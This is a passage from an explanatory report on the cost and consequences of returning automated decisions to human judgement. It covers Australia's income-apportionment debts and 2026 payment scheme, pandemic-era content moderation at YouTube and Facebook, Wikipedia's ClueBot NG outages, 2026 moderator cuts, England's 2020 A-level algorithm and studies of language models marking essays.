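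If the agency had sent out the first results, a few people would have mistakenly received demands or refunds for tens of thousands of dollars. Errors of this size are alarming when the median correction was under A$100. Checks caught them, but a full recalculation would have meant checking millions of cases as well as recalculating them.

The emails also show that recalculations slowed from an average of 3 hours 15 minutes on 29 August to 4 hours 46 minutes a week later. The longest took 16 hours. Staff may have started with the simpler cases, though the emails do not confirm this. By 6 September staff had examined 990 debts and found 653 affected by apportionment, but only 79 of those had enough evidence on file to recalculate. Unlike the debts in the second exercise, these were possible overpayments that the agency had not yet formally raised, which probably explains why so much less evidence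 was on file.

### What it would cost to correct everything

According to the department's analysis, the full process takes 7.5 hours for a simple debt and 30 for a complex one, spread over about two months. That includes finding the person, asking for old payslips, writing to employers and banks, and paying any refund. The sampling exercises skipped these steps. In the second exercise, the average time from opening a record to finishing the recalculation ranged from about 1.5 to 4.5 hours, depending on the type of case.

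If 63 percent of the 5.5 million debts are affected, just under 3.5 million need recalculating. At 7.5 to 30 hours each, that would take between 26 million and 104 million hours. Christopher Rudge, a health law academic, writes in the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) that the government had assigned 150 public servants to the problem, each costing A$117,400 a year. Assuming 1,650 working hours a year, an hour of one public servant's time costs about A$71. The following estimates are rough, unofficial calculations from these figures.

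| Time per debt | Labour cost per debt | Total hours | Years for 150 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours (fastest average in the second sample) | A$107 | 5 million | 21 |
| 7.5 hours (simple debt) | A$534 | 26 million | 105 |
| 30 hours (complex debt) | A$2,135 | 104 million | 420 |

If the official timings are right, even a simple recalculation costs more than five times the median correction, and more than the median debt. The department had some reason to make recalculation look hard, since it was arguing for another option. But even at the fastest average time in the sample, one correction would cost slightly more than the typical person stood to gain or lose by it.

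None of this includes the 2 million debts that apportionment did not affect, which staff would have to open to rule out. It also leaves out the burden on employers and banks. The department expected to send them 2.6 million requests, at about four hours each, for records that in many cases no longer existed.

More money would not have solved this quickly. According to the department's analysis, the work "cannot be addressed by simply increasing staffing" because of the expertise it requires. That is the department's own judgement, but the samples support it. Some staff assigned to the first exercise did not know how to use the calculation tool, so the agency had to split its workforce to let those who did concentrate on recalculating. The agency later warned that such staff were scarce and that the calculations got harder as debts got older. The same staff also handled current claims, so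 reassigning thousands of them would have created a new backlog among people who needed payments now.

The case for individual review is stronger for the 148,000 debts still under recovery. They averaged A$7,880, nearly ten times the average for all potentially affected debts. In the sample, the debts that fell lost 20 percent of their combined value. On a debt of A$7,880, that would be almost A$1,600, enough to pay for a fairly long recalculation. Recalculating all 148,000 would cost roughly A$80 million to A$315 million in labour and take the 150 staff about four to eighteen years. However, the department found that larger debts in the sample were more likely to rise, or to fall only a little. It did not score recalculating only the debts under recovery as a separate option.

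### Making the old debts lawful

The department compared six options. Officials scored each for its effect on six groups, such as people with affected debts, employers and the wider public. The department also estimated the ten-year cost to people and organisations outside government.

| Option | Total score | Cost outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything paused | −3 | No estimate |
| Waive and refund all 5.5 million debts | −1 | Saves A$18 million |
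| Find and recalculate every affected debt | −8 | A$1,422 million |
| Make the old method lawful retrospectively | +1 | A$3 million |
| Make it lawful and waive up to A$200 of each paused debt | +1 | Saves about A$1 million |
| Make it lawful and offer payments | +2 | A$59 million |

A full waiver would have been the closest equivalent to how Robodebt ended. Staff would not have had to recalculate the debts, but the government would have had to refund A$4 billion, most of it to people who had been overpaid. The waiver would also have taken thousands of staff several years, because over half the debts belonged to people who no longer received benefits and whose addresses and bank details might be decades out of date.

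A law could settle the amounts in a day by declaring that past decisions were not invalid merely because staff had used income apportionment. The department would then have no incorrect amounts to find and could resume the paused work. The proposed payments, meant to acknowledge the mistake and compensate people, would be set by a formula based on the size of the debt, so staff would not need to recalculate anything.

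The scores are better grounds for ruling out full recalculation than for choosing among the last three options, which finished within a point of each other. All six groups had the same weight, so inconvenience to employers counted as much as the effect on people who had been overcharged. The department's three criteria were lawfulness, fairness and timeliness, but officials assumed that every option except doing nothing would be lawful and left lawfulness out of the scores. That assumption favoured the options that changed the law over the one that applied existing law.

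The government chose the last option. In *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system*, ministers Gallagher and Plibersek (2025) said this would avoid the significant cost of recalculating potentially millions of debts. The same A$300 million package raised the threshold for waiving small accidental debts to A$250 because, they said, recovering such a debt often costs more than it brings in. They expected the change to remove about 1.2 million debts.

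Critics did not dispute that recalculation would be expensive. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that the law "denies people the chance to have their cases properly considered". The Australian Council of Social Service wanted the government to waive the outstanding debts. The Parliamentary Library noted that the bill's explanatory memorandum gave no justification for changing the law retrospectively, although an accompanying human rights statement argued that the change was proportionate because of the cost of recalculation.

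The department also defended the old method as reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is a poor argument, since people are unlikely to challenge a calculation they can't follow, whether it is right or wrong. When Services Australia tested letters about income apportionment on its customers, it found the subject difficult to explain.

The objection is most serious where the debt led to a criminal conviction. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between May 2018 and May 2023 had involved income apportionment. In November 2023, two people convicted in affected cases were serving custodial sentences. The Ombudsman complained that the bill did not address wrongful prosecutions. Although the average error is small, the size of a defendant's debt may have influenced the charge or the sentence. An individual recalculation therefore matters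 far more to a defendant than the change in the debt alone, and Services Australia still offers one to people who appeal.

### The payment scheme in 2026

Parliament passed the law in late 2025, and applications for payments opened on 30 January 2026. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out the scale:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than A$200 | The full debt |
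| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

The scheme is generous to most people. A typical applicant with a debt of A$330 receives A$200, about twice the median change in the sample, and even people whose debts were set too low can apply. Small debts were the most likely to fall by a large share of their value, and the scheme repays the smallest in full. But it treats people badly if their debts were far too high. Someone who repaid A$6,000 and should have owed nothing gets A$600.

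Someone offered a payment can refuse it and ask for a review, but the new law has made reviews less useful. Reviewers must first look for evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. If the payslips show only totals for a pay period, reviewers must now apportion the income, which is how the disputed debt arose. A review can therefore help people who kept detailed payslips but is unlikely to help others. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue over the use of apportionment in that debt.

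The formula spares Services Australia from recalculating each debt, but the agency still has to decide whether apportionment was likely to have affected it. The department expected about 900,000 people to apply, with 1.6 million debts between them. In the second sampling exercise, this first check took an average of 35 to 78 minutes, depending on the type of record. At that pace, checking all the debts would take 0.9 to 2.1 million hours, or four to eight years for a team of 150. The department aims to finish by June 2029. The agency will need more staff or a quicker test, and it has some room to presume in the applicant's favour because a debt need only be "likely" to have been affected.

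By early September 2026 the agency had begun sending results but would not say how long an application would take. Applications close on 29 January 2027, and the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* guide allows another year only if special circumstances prevented someone from applying. Because the scheme pays only those who apply, the department's forecast leaves out about 2 million of the 3 million people who may have had an affected debt. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) called on the government to contact them directly.

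The court case concerned Matthew Chaplin, who had worked casually in a grocery store while on youth allowance in 2014–15. His payslips did not show which days he had worked. The department raised a debt against him in 2019, and he argued that if officials could not tell in which fortnight he had earned the money, they could not count it at all. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously rejected this argument. When officials cannot tell when income was earned, they must count it in the fortnight in which they can establish that the person received it (Dino, 2026, *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*).

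The ruling confirmed that a lawful way to calculate these debts had existed all along. Staff had already used the date of payment for 413 of the 457 recalculations in the second sampling exercise. Recalculation was still unaffordable with the law settled, because most of the work was finding old evidence and applying the rules to it.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Reviewing every case by hand can work if there are fewer cases and more of them are wrong. In October 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment benefits that accused people of fraud, often without an employee looking at the file. Penalties could reach four times the supposed overpayment. By August 2017 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings from a period of nearly two years. It reversed around 85 percent of the findings that the system had made alone.

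Michigan had about a ninetieth as many cases as Australia, and the files were only a few years old. Its reviewers also had the simpler task of deciding whether there was evidence of fraud, while Australian staff had to reconstruct earnings fortnight by fortnight. And clearing someone of fraud is worth much more than adjusting a debt by A$100. Michigan's agency was right to review more than the fully automated cases, because it also reversed about 44 percent of the findings in which an employee had played some part.

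The Dutch government tried to combine a formula with individual review. Its tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, often demanding that they repay years of benefits over minor mistakes. In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent who passed a short initial check. Parents could then ask for a full assessment of their case, and after that claim for further losses.

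Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023. Many waited years for the full assessment, well past the legal deadline. Some went to court over the delay, which made more work for the organisation handling their files. The government initially set aside about half a billion euros, but the cost grew to several billion.

The flat payment got money to many parents sooner than a full assessment could have. A backlog still formed, because €30,000 gave everyone who might qualify a good reason to apply, and accepting it did not close the case. Australia's payments are far smaller and do close the case. This protects the agency from a second queue, but it leaves people whose losses were much larger than the formula allows without full compensation.

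## Returning content moderation to human reviewers

When Services Australia began to doubt the debts it was collecting, it could stop collecting them while it decided what to do. Online platforms can't pause moderation, because posts arrive around the clock and each one is either visible or hidden while it waits for a reviewer. Harmful posts left up reach more people every hour, and the audience for a harmless post that was taken down may have moved on by the time somebody restores it.

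The order of review matters because some posts spread much faster than others. Suppose a reviewer can check only one of two posts in the next hour. One has a 10 percent chance of breaking the rules and will get 50,000 views, while the other has a 90 percent chance but will get only 100 views. Leaving the popular post up means 5,000 harmful views on average, against 90 for the other, so the reviewer should start with the popular one. The order reverses if the obscure post is far more serious, such as a live video in which someone threatens suicide. On a large platform the queue never empties, and reviewers may never see posts near the bottom of the ranking.

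### YouTube in 2020

In the spring of 2020, platforms lost human reviewers rather than automated systems, which gives a fairly good idea of what the reviewers had been contributing. YouTube kept its review teams at home to protect them from Covid-19, which greatly reduced its review capacity. Normally its software flags videos that may break the rules, and people decide whether they do. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), people clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

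YouTube let software remove many videos without a human check, knowing that some of them would be innocent. Removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

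Across the whole site, YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. That is about 1.9 times as many, though YouTube called it more than double. To limit the damage to people who make videos, the company put extra resources into appeals and mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to someone losing their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

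According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, creators appealed 325,000 removals in the second quarter, up from 166,000 in the first, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%. By August, YouTube was bringing reviewers back and assigning them where it thought they would make the most difference.

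### Why the success rate of appeals is not an error rate

Appeal results don't show that half of YouTube's removals were mistakes, because creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals, and people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the 100 wronged creators appeal, along with 10 of the other 900, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, two-thirds of appeals succeed. If only 5 of the wronged creators appeal, along with the same 10 others, one-third succeed, although the platform's error rate is 10 percent in both cases.

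If reviewers judged the appeals correctly, the 161,000 reinstated videos mean that at least 1.4 percent of the quarter's removals were wrong. The true figure was probably much higher, because many flagged videos that reviewers would normally have cleared must have come down without anyone looking at them. Creators also had less reason to appeal when a removal brought no strike.

The change between quarters is better evidence. Creators appealed 2.7 percent of removals in the first quarter and 2.9 percent in the second, so they were about as willing to appeal as before. But the share of all removals that YouTube reversed on appeal doubled, from 0.7 to 1.4 percent. This is consistent with a real loss of accuracy, though it doesn't show how large the loss was.

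A proper estimate needs a sample that doesn't depend on who complains. Meta now has people judge samples of its enforcement decisions, sometimes with two people on each case and a third to settle disagreements. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. These figures exclude harmful posts that stay up, which Meta estimates separately from samples of what users see.

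### Facebook in the same months

Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and gave its software more to do. It used AI to rank the posts awaiting review by severity, whether users or the software had flagged them, and gave the most serious to people. In effect, it raised the threshold for sending a post to a human reviewer, as an overloaded team should.

Facebook wanted reviewers to concentrate on suicide and self-injury and on the sexual exploitation of children, but these were the posts they were least able to review. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge, explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that the material was too graphic for people to look at at home with others around. By August most reviewers were working online again, but Facebook had brought only a small number back to offices where they could review this material. Counting all reviewers would therefore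 have overstated its capacity for the most serious cases.

Rosen acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that the effect was large in some categories. The table shows how many million posts the company removed or otherwise acted on. The earlier figures also appear in Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020), and those for July to September come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

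| | January–March 2020 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Instagram: hate speech | 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

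Instagram's figures for suicide and self-injury content are the clearest sign of what the reviewers contributed. The figures fell by 79 percent and recovered completely in the next quarter. On Facebook, the same category fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. But it had been 5 million at the end of 2019, before the reviewers went home, so something else must also have been reducing it.

Such steep falls may occur partly because a reviewer's decision affects more than one post. When a person removes something, Facebook's software looks for identical and near-identical copies and removes those too. It also learns from the decision. When a reviewer stops work, the platform can lose those extra removals as well.

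Facebook's hate speech figure, by contrast, rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which the company attributed to extending automatic detection to more languages. A French journalist asked Rosen whether people stuck at home were posting more hate. Rosen again credited the technology, but Facebook had not yet published an estimate of how much hate speech its users saw. The increase could have come from a combination of better detection, more hate speech and more mistakes.

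Appeals, which would normally have given some warning of mistakes, had fallen almost to zero. Facebook let users register their disagreement but told them that "we likely won’t review content a second time". Staff looked for patterns in the complaints and restored posts where they found a problem. By Gizmodo's count, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate, all without an appeal.

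The terrorism figure alone is more than three times the number of videos YouTube reinstated on appeal. When many mistakes share a cause, a few reviewers can correct them by looking for that cause. This helps much less when someone's post was removed for an unusual reason.

Facebook also stopped estimating how often users saw violent posts or nudity, because it prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. This was understandable in an emergency, but it meant that when the company acted on 10 million fewer violent and graphic posts than in the previous quarter, it had no estimate of how many more of them people saw as a result.

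### Wikipedia without ClueBot NG

Wikipedia offers a cleaner test, because its human reviewers kept working when an automated one stopped. Anyone can edit most of its pages, and changes usually appear immediately, so vandalism has to be reverted, which means restoring the earlier version. ClueBot NG does this automatically, and in 2011 it was one of the most prolific anti-vandalism programs on the English-language site.

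In the first half of that year, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days to weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as natural experiments to test an argument from Geiger's earlier papers, that Wikipedia could not keep running without such bots. It compared how fast three groups reviewed edits: fully automatic bots, people using software tools to find and undo bad edits, and people working without such tools.

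With ClueBot NG down, the time it took to revert an edit on Wikipedia almost doubled. The share of new edits that were reverted also fell significantly, but when Geiger and Halfaker followed the edits for longer, they found that other editors and programs had eventually reverted the vandalism.

The delay still harmed readers. By Little's law, if vandalism continues at its usual rate, doubling the average time a bad edit stays up doubles the number visible at any moment. A reader during an outage would then have been about twice as likely to land on a vandalised page.

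Wikipedia is the clearest case of a fallback that worked, but it had several advantages that a welfare agency or a video platform lacks. It keeps every old version of a page, so an editor can undo vandalism in seconds. Its volunteers were already patrolling edits, many of them with good tools, so nobody had to recruit or train them. Any reader who came across a bad edit could also fix it, whereas a YouTube viewer can only report a video and wait for the platform to act.

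ClueBot NG's longest outages lasted only weeks, though, and volunteers who put in extra hours for a few weeks might not do so for a year. Some of the people who took over its work used software tools, so the study doesn't measure what people can catch without them. The study also counts an edit as vandalism only if someone reverted it, so it would miss a subtle false statement that ClueBot NG would have caught but every editor overlooked.

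### Who would take the work back in 2026

In 2020, Facebook and YouTube could start restoring human review within months because they still had reviewers to bring back. Since then, Meta and TikTok have been cutting the reviewers who would have to take over if their automated systems failed.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation companies. These companies, such as Accenture, employ people who review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, later reported that large language models had replaced half of all human review requests. Meta expected them to handle nine in ten tasks for some kinds of content by the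 end of 2026.

Automating nine-tenths of review tasks is not quite the same as replacing nine-tenths of reviewers, which is how the headline of *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan. If AI takes the quick cases and leaves the slow ones, the remaining tenth of the tasks could keep far more than a tenth of the reviewers busy.

The best staffing figures come from reports that large platforms must publish under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online content. According to Social Media Today, Meta's EU moderation staff fell 23 percent, from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41 percent from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). However, TikTok had added 64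 people since its previous report.

In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, Israel (2026) describes moderator layoffs in Ireland and Spain as partly automation and partly relocation of jobs, so the European figures probably overstate the loss of reviewers worldwide. But a reviewer in another country is a useful replacement only if they know the language, and often the local politics and slang.

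Some former reviewers are trying to get their jobs back. Telus International, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported in September that a union had asked a court to cancel the redundancies. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that moderators fired by TikTok are also contesting the cuts. Unless a court reverses the layoffs, a platform that wanted such teams back would have to sign new contracts and wait for the contractor to hire and train people.

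### How often the machines are wrong

Meta has a reasonable case for automation. In early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. The company promises to deploy each system only after it consistently outperforms current methods. Meta ran these tests itself and chose which tasks to publicise, but the results are plausible. Human reviewers also get tired, and the scale of the work suits a machine.

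A system that is better on average can still fail suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for "a very brief period". Nightingale reported in The Post Millennial that Meta had counted about 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the previous quarter, or roughly 570,000 a day. If the usual rate was similar in late 2025, the bug added more than half a million mistaken removals each day it lasted.

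A gradual decline in accuracy would be harder to see in the published counts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the number of wrongful removals rises when the company acts on more posts, even if its accuracy stays the same. The number can also fall because the company acts on fewer posts. Social Media Today argued that Meta's drop in mistakes during 2025 came with less enforcement against bullying and harassment, so more harmful posts were probably staying up.

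Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, overturned 70 percent of the cases it reviewed in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech. According to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, the overturn rate was 83 percent for TikTok, 74 percent for Instagram, 61 percent for Facebook and 58 percent for YouTube.

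These rates are not good evidence that staff cuts caused TikTok's poor result. They come from disputed cases, which have the same bias as YouTube's appeals, and the four platforms may have attracted different kinds of dispute. The rates also do not separate human decisions from automated ones.

Wrongful account bans are even harder to count. A banned user can lose years of photographs, contacts and business, so a mistaken ban does more damage than the loss of one post. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the Board, a panel Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is examining for the first time how the company disables accounts. Outsiders have little other information. Appeals Centre Europe says the big platforms have stonewalled its attempts to review suspended accounts.

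### What a reversion would leave undone

Meta has so far cut its review staff in Europe by a smaller share than the work it has automated, which leaves it some room to reverse course. As a rough guide, suppose its reviewers had just enough time for every request before language models took over half of them. If a staff 23 percent smaller took that half back, it could handle 77 of every 100 requests, and the other 23 would join a backlog or go unread. If staffing later falls to a tenth of its old level, to match the nine in ten tasks Meta hopes to automate, reviewers could handle only 10 of every 100.

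Meta could also have its own employees review content. In 2020, Facebook's full-time staff, who normally trained and managed the contractors, reviewed more of the most harmful content themselves. The company still intends to keep experts to design, train and evaluate its AI, but they are a much smaller group than the contractors were.

Some of the work has no former reviewers who could be rehired to do it. Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier coverage was limited to about 80 languages. Meta has probably never had a team of reviewers for many of the added languages. The systems also stop about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. If Meta switched the systems off, those scams would go through again, even if it rehired every reviewer it has lost.

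## When human judgement sets a different standard: exam grades and cheating cases

An institution that hires back enough reviewers can decide as many cases as before. But the reviewers may use different evidence from the machine, or answer a slightly different question, and then nobody can fairly compare decisions from before and after the switch. England had this problem in August 2020, when teachers' judgements replaced an algorithm's grades for a whole year group.

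### England's A-level grades in 2020

Students in England usually take A levels at 18, and many university offers depend on the grades. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Each student would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to a report by the exam regulator Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

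Ofqual's April 2020 guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), required schools to submit a grade for each student in each subject and rank the students within each grade. Some teachers would be more generous than others, so exam boards planned to correct for this statistically. Ofqual had already warned ministers on 16 March that it would be "challenging, if not impossible, to attempt to moderate estimates" fairly. An MP read out this warning in a parliamentary debate, recorded in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020).

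The algorithm, which Ofqual called the direct centre-level performance approach, did not really moderate the teachers' grades. In large classes it ignored them and used only the ranking. It first worked out what share of the class should get each grade, based on the school's results from 2017 to 2019 and on how well the students had done in their GCSEs, the exams they sat at 16. If every student had GCSE results, the sum was:

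share getting a grade = school's past share + (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for earlier students)

Suppose a school where 20 percent of students used to get at least an A has a class of 25. GCSE results predict 26 percent for this class and 22 percent for the earlier ones, so the target is 20 + 26 − 22 = 24 percent, or six students. If the teacher gave nine students an A, the top six in the ranking get one and the other three get a B (before a final national adjustment). Those three lose their As because of how earlier students at their school did.

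Correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) includes a warning, written before the results came out, that this would penalise students at improving schools. Small classes were treated differently because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will perform. Teachers' grades stood in classes of about five or fewer and were given some weight in classes of up to about fifteen. Private schools have more classes that small, so their students were more likely to keep a generous grade from their teachers.

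Students got their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades in England, about 280,000. Most of these fell by one grade, but 3.3 percent of all grades fell by two and 0.2 percent by three. Overall, results were still slightly better than the year before. The algorithm had kept national standards steady, as intended, but its calculations could not convincingly justify an individual student's lower grade.

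After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm. Each student received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. The switch was fast because schools had already submitted all their grades in June, so nobody had to judge any extra cases and no backlog formed.

But the teachers had been predicting grades, which can produce a different set of grades from an exam, even when each prediction is reasonable. If ten students each have a 60 percent chance of a B and would otherwise get a C, a teacher who gives each student the most likely grade awards ten Bs, while an exam would produce about six. If the chance of a B were 40 percent, the same rule would produce ten Cs, so such predictions don't always inflate grades. They do if teachers give borderline students the benefit of the doubt,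 as many understandably did.

| A levels in England | How students got their grades | Share at A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020, first results | Algorithm | 27.6% |
| 2020, final results | Higher of teacher's grade and algorithm's | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Adapted exams, more generous grading | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Normal exams | 26.5% |

The share of top grades was one and a half times that of 2019. Universities had already filled many places based on the first results. The admissions service, UCAS, estimated that about 15,000 students who had missed out on their first choice now had the grades for it. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but universities asked some students to wait until 2021 because their courses were full, which left fewer places for the next year's applicants.

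Returning to the old standard took three years. Exams resumed in 2022 with adaptations and a different grading policy, according to Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2023*. Normal exam grading returned only in 2023, and Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024* notes that it still included protection against national results falling below those of 2019. An employer comparing a school leaver from 2021 with one from 2023 can't tell from their grades alone which did better.

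The change was also uneven. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results, probably because their students had more room to move up. The gap between boys and girls at A level also changed. Subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's 2020 grades therefore wouldn't make them comparable with earlier ones. Going back to the algorithm wouldn't either, because Ofqual's estimates of how hard it was to get a given grade in each subject shifted more between 2019 and 2020 than in the previous year, and they varied between subjects to a similar extent for the teachers' grades and the algorithm's.

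### How far human markers agree

Normal exam grades are themselves an imperfect standard for judging the grades given by the algorithm and the teachers. *School exams don’t have to be fair* (Sherwood, 2020) reports that Glenys Stacey, Ofqual's acting chief regulator, acknowledged to MPs on 2 September that exam grades are "reliable to one grade either way". She was speaking at the session published as House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). A difference of one grade can decide whether someone gets into university.

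The best figures come from *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira. It used 16.4 million comparisons from four exam boards, mostly from summer 2017. Like New Jersey's contractor, the boards test their markers with pre-scored answers, for which the senior examiners' mark counts as the "definitive" one. Rhead and colleagues used the differences on each question to estimate how far a student's total mark might differ from the definitive total, and how often that would change the student's grade.

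| Subject | Typical chance of receiving the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% |
| Physics | 88% |
| Economics | 74% |
| English literature | 58% |
| History | 56% |
| English language and literature | 52% |

Grades are least consistent in essay subjects because good examiners can legitimately value the same answer differently. A difference of a mark or two also changes more grades when the grade boundaries are close together. For every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 95 percent.

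In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood weighted the figures by the number of students in each subject and concluded that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. "Wrong" is too strong, since the exam boards record only one acceptable mark for each answer even when there are several. Sherwood also describes the study as blind double marking of exams, but fewer than 200,000 of the comparisons came from double marking, and nobody regraded whole exams. On the other hand, the study compares ordinary examiners with senior ones, and two ordinary examiners would probably agree even less often.

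This matters whenever an institution tests a machine against a human marker. Imagine a careful panel decides whether each of 100 essays should pass. An ordinary marker and a machine each match the panel's decision on 70 essays, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Marker right | Marker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 49 | 21 |
| **Machine wrong** | 21 | 9 |

The marker and the machine disagree on 42 of the 100 essays, and the machine is right on half of those. Treating the marker's verdicts as the truth would put the machine's error rate at 42 percent, when it is 30. Even a perfect machine would appear to be wrong on 30 essays, because the marker is wrong on that many. Agreement can also mislead, because the marker and the machine give the same wrong verdict on nine essays.

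### Two comparisons from 2026

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study led from Cambridge, ran into this difficulty. It collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025. The language models Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked them. The team tried 27 versions of the instructions with each model, some with detailed marking criteria and a warning not to bunch marks in the middle. It used a fifth of the essays to choose the best version, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

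| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference, in marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

If anything, these results overstate the models' performance, because they include the essays used to choose the instructions. OpRaise judged that agreement at Cambridge, measured as a correlation, was close to what the sector would expect between two human markers. Agreement was lower at the other two universities, so a university can't assume that another university's result will hold for its own students.

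The models' marks agreed much more with one another than with the human marks. When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini and Claude gave the identical mark at least 98 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84 percent of the time. This consistency does not prove accuracy, because the models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, features that had almost no bearing on the human marks.

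The models also pulled marks towards the middle. Essays that people had marked at 75 got several marks less from every model, and essays at 50 got several more. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous first marker, so a second mark will tend to be lower. But a second human marker would normally spread marks about as widely as the first, while the models' spread was between 47 and 82 percent of the human one.

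If a machine's marks are less spread out than human marks, a return to human marking would be very noticeable. Suppose human marks average 62 with a standard deviation of 8. About 16 percent of essays then reach 70, the usual mark for a first-class degree. If the machine's marks have the same average but 60 percent of the spread, only about 5 percent reach 70. If a university went back to human markers, the number of first-class marks would triple and there would be more very low marks too, although the students' work had not changed.

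*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger compression in 50 first-year bioscience essays. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, each marked the essays on seven criteria under four conditions. Two conditions supplied only the marking criteria, and one of these ran all the essays through a single chat. The other two added examples of human marks, either alone or with the marker's feedback.

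The models' mean marks were fairly close to the human mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. Marks for individual essays differed more, with gaps of up to 24. According to the fitted model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person had marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80. Human examples helped only a little, and not in every case.

Only one person marked each of these essays, so some of the disagreement is probably human error. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the machine with a mark that several people have agreed on, which would be a much fairer test. Both studies also used models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones may match human marks more closely. The studies do show that replacing human marks with machine marks would change who gets a first, but neither shows that the machine is wrong whenever it differs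 from a marker.

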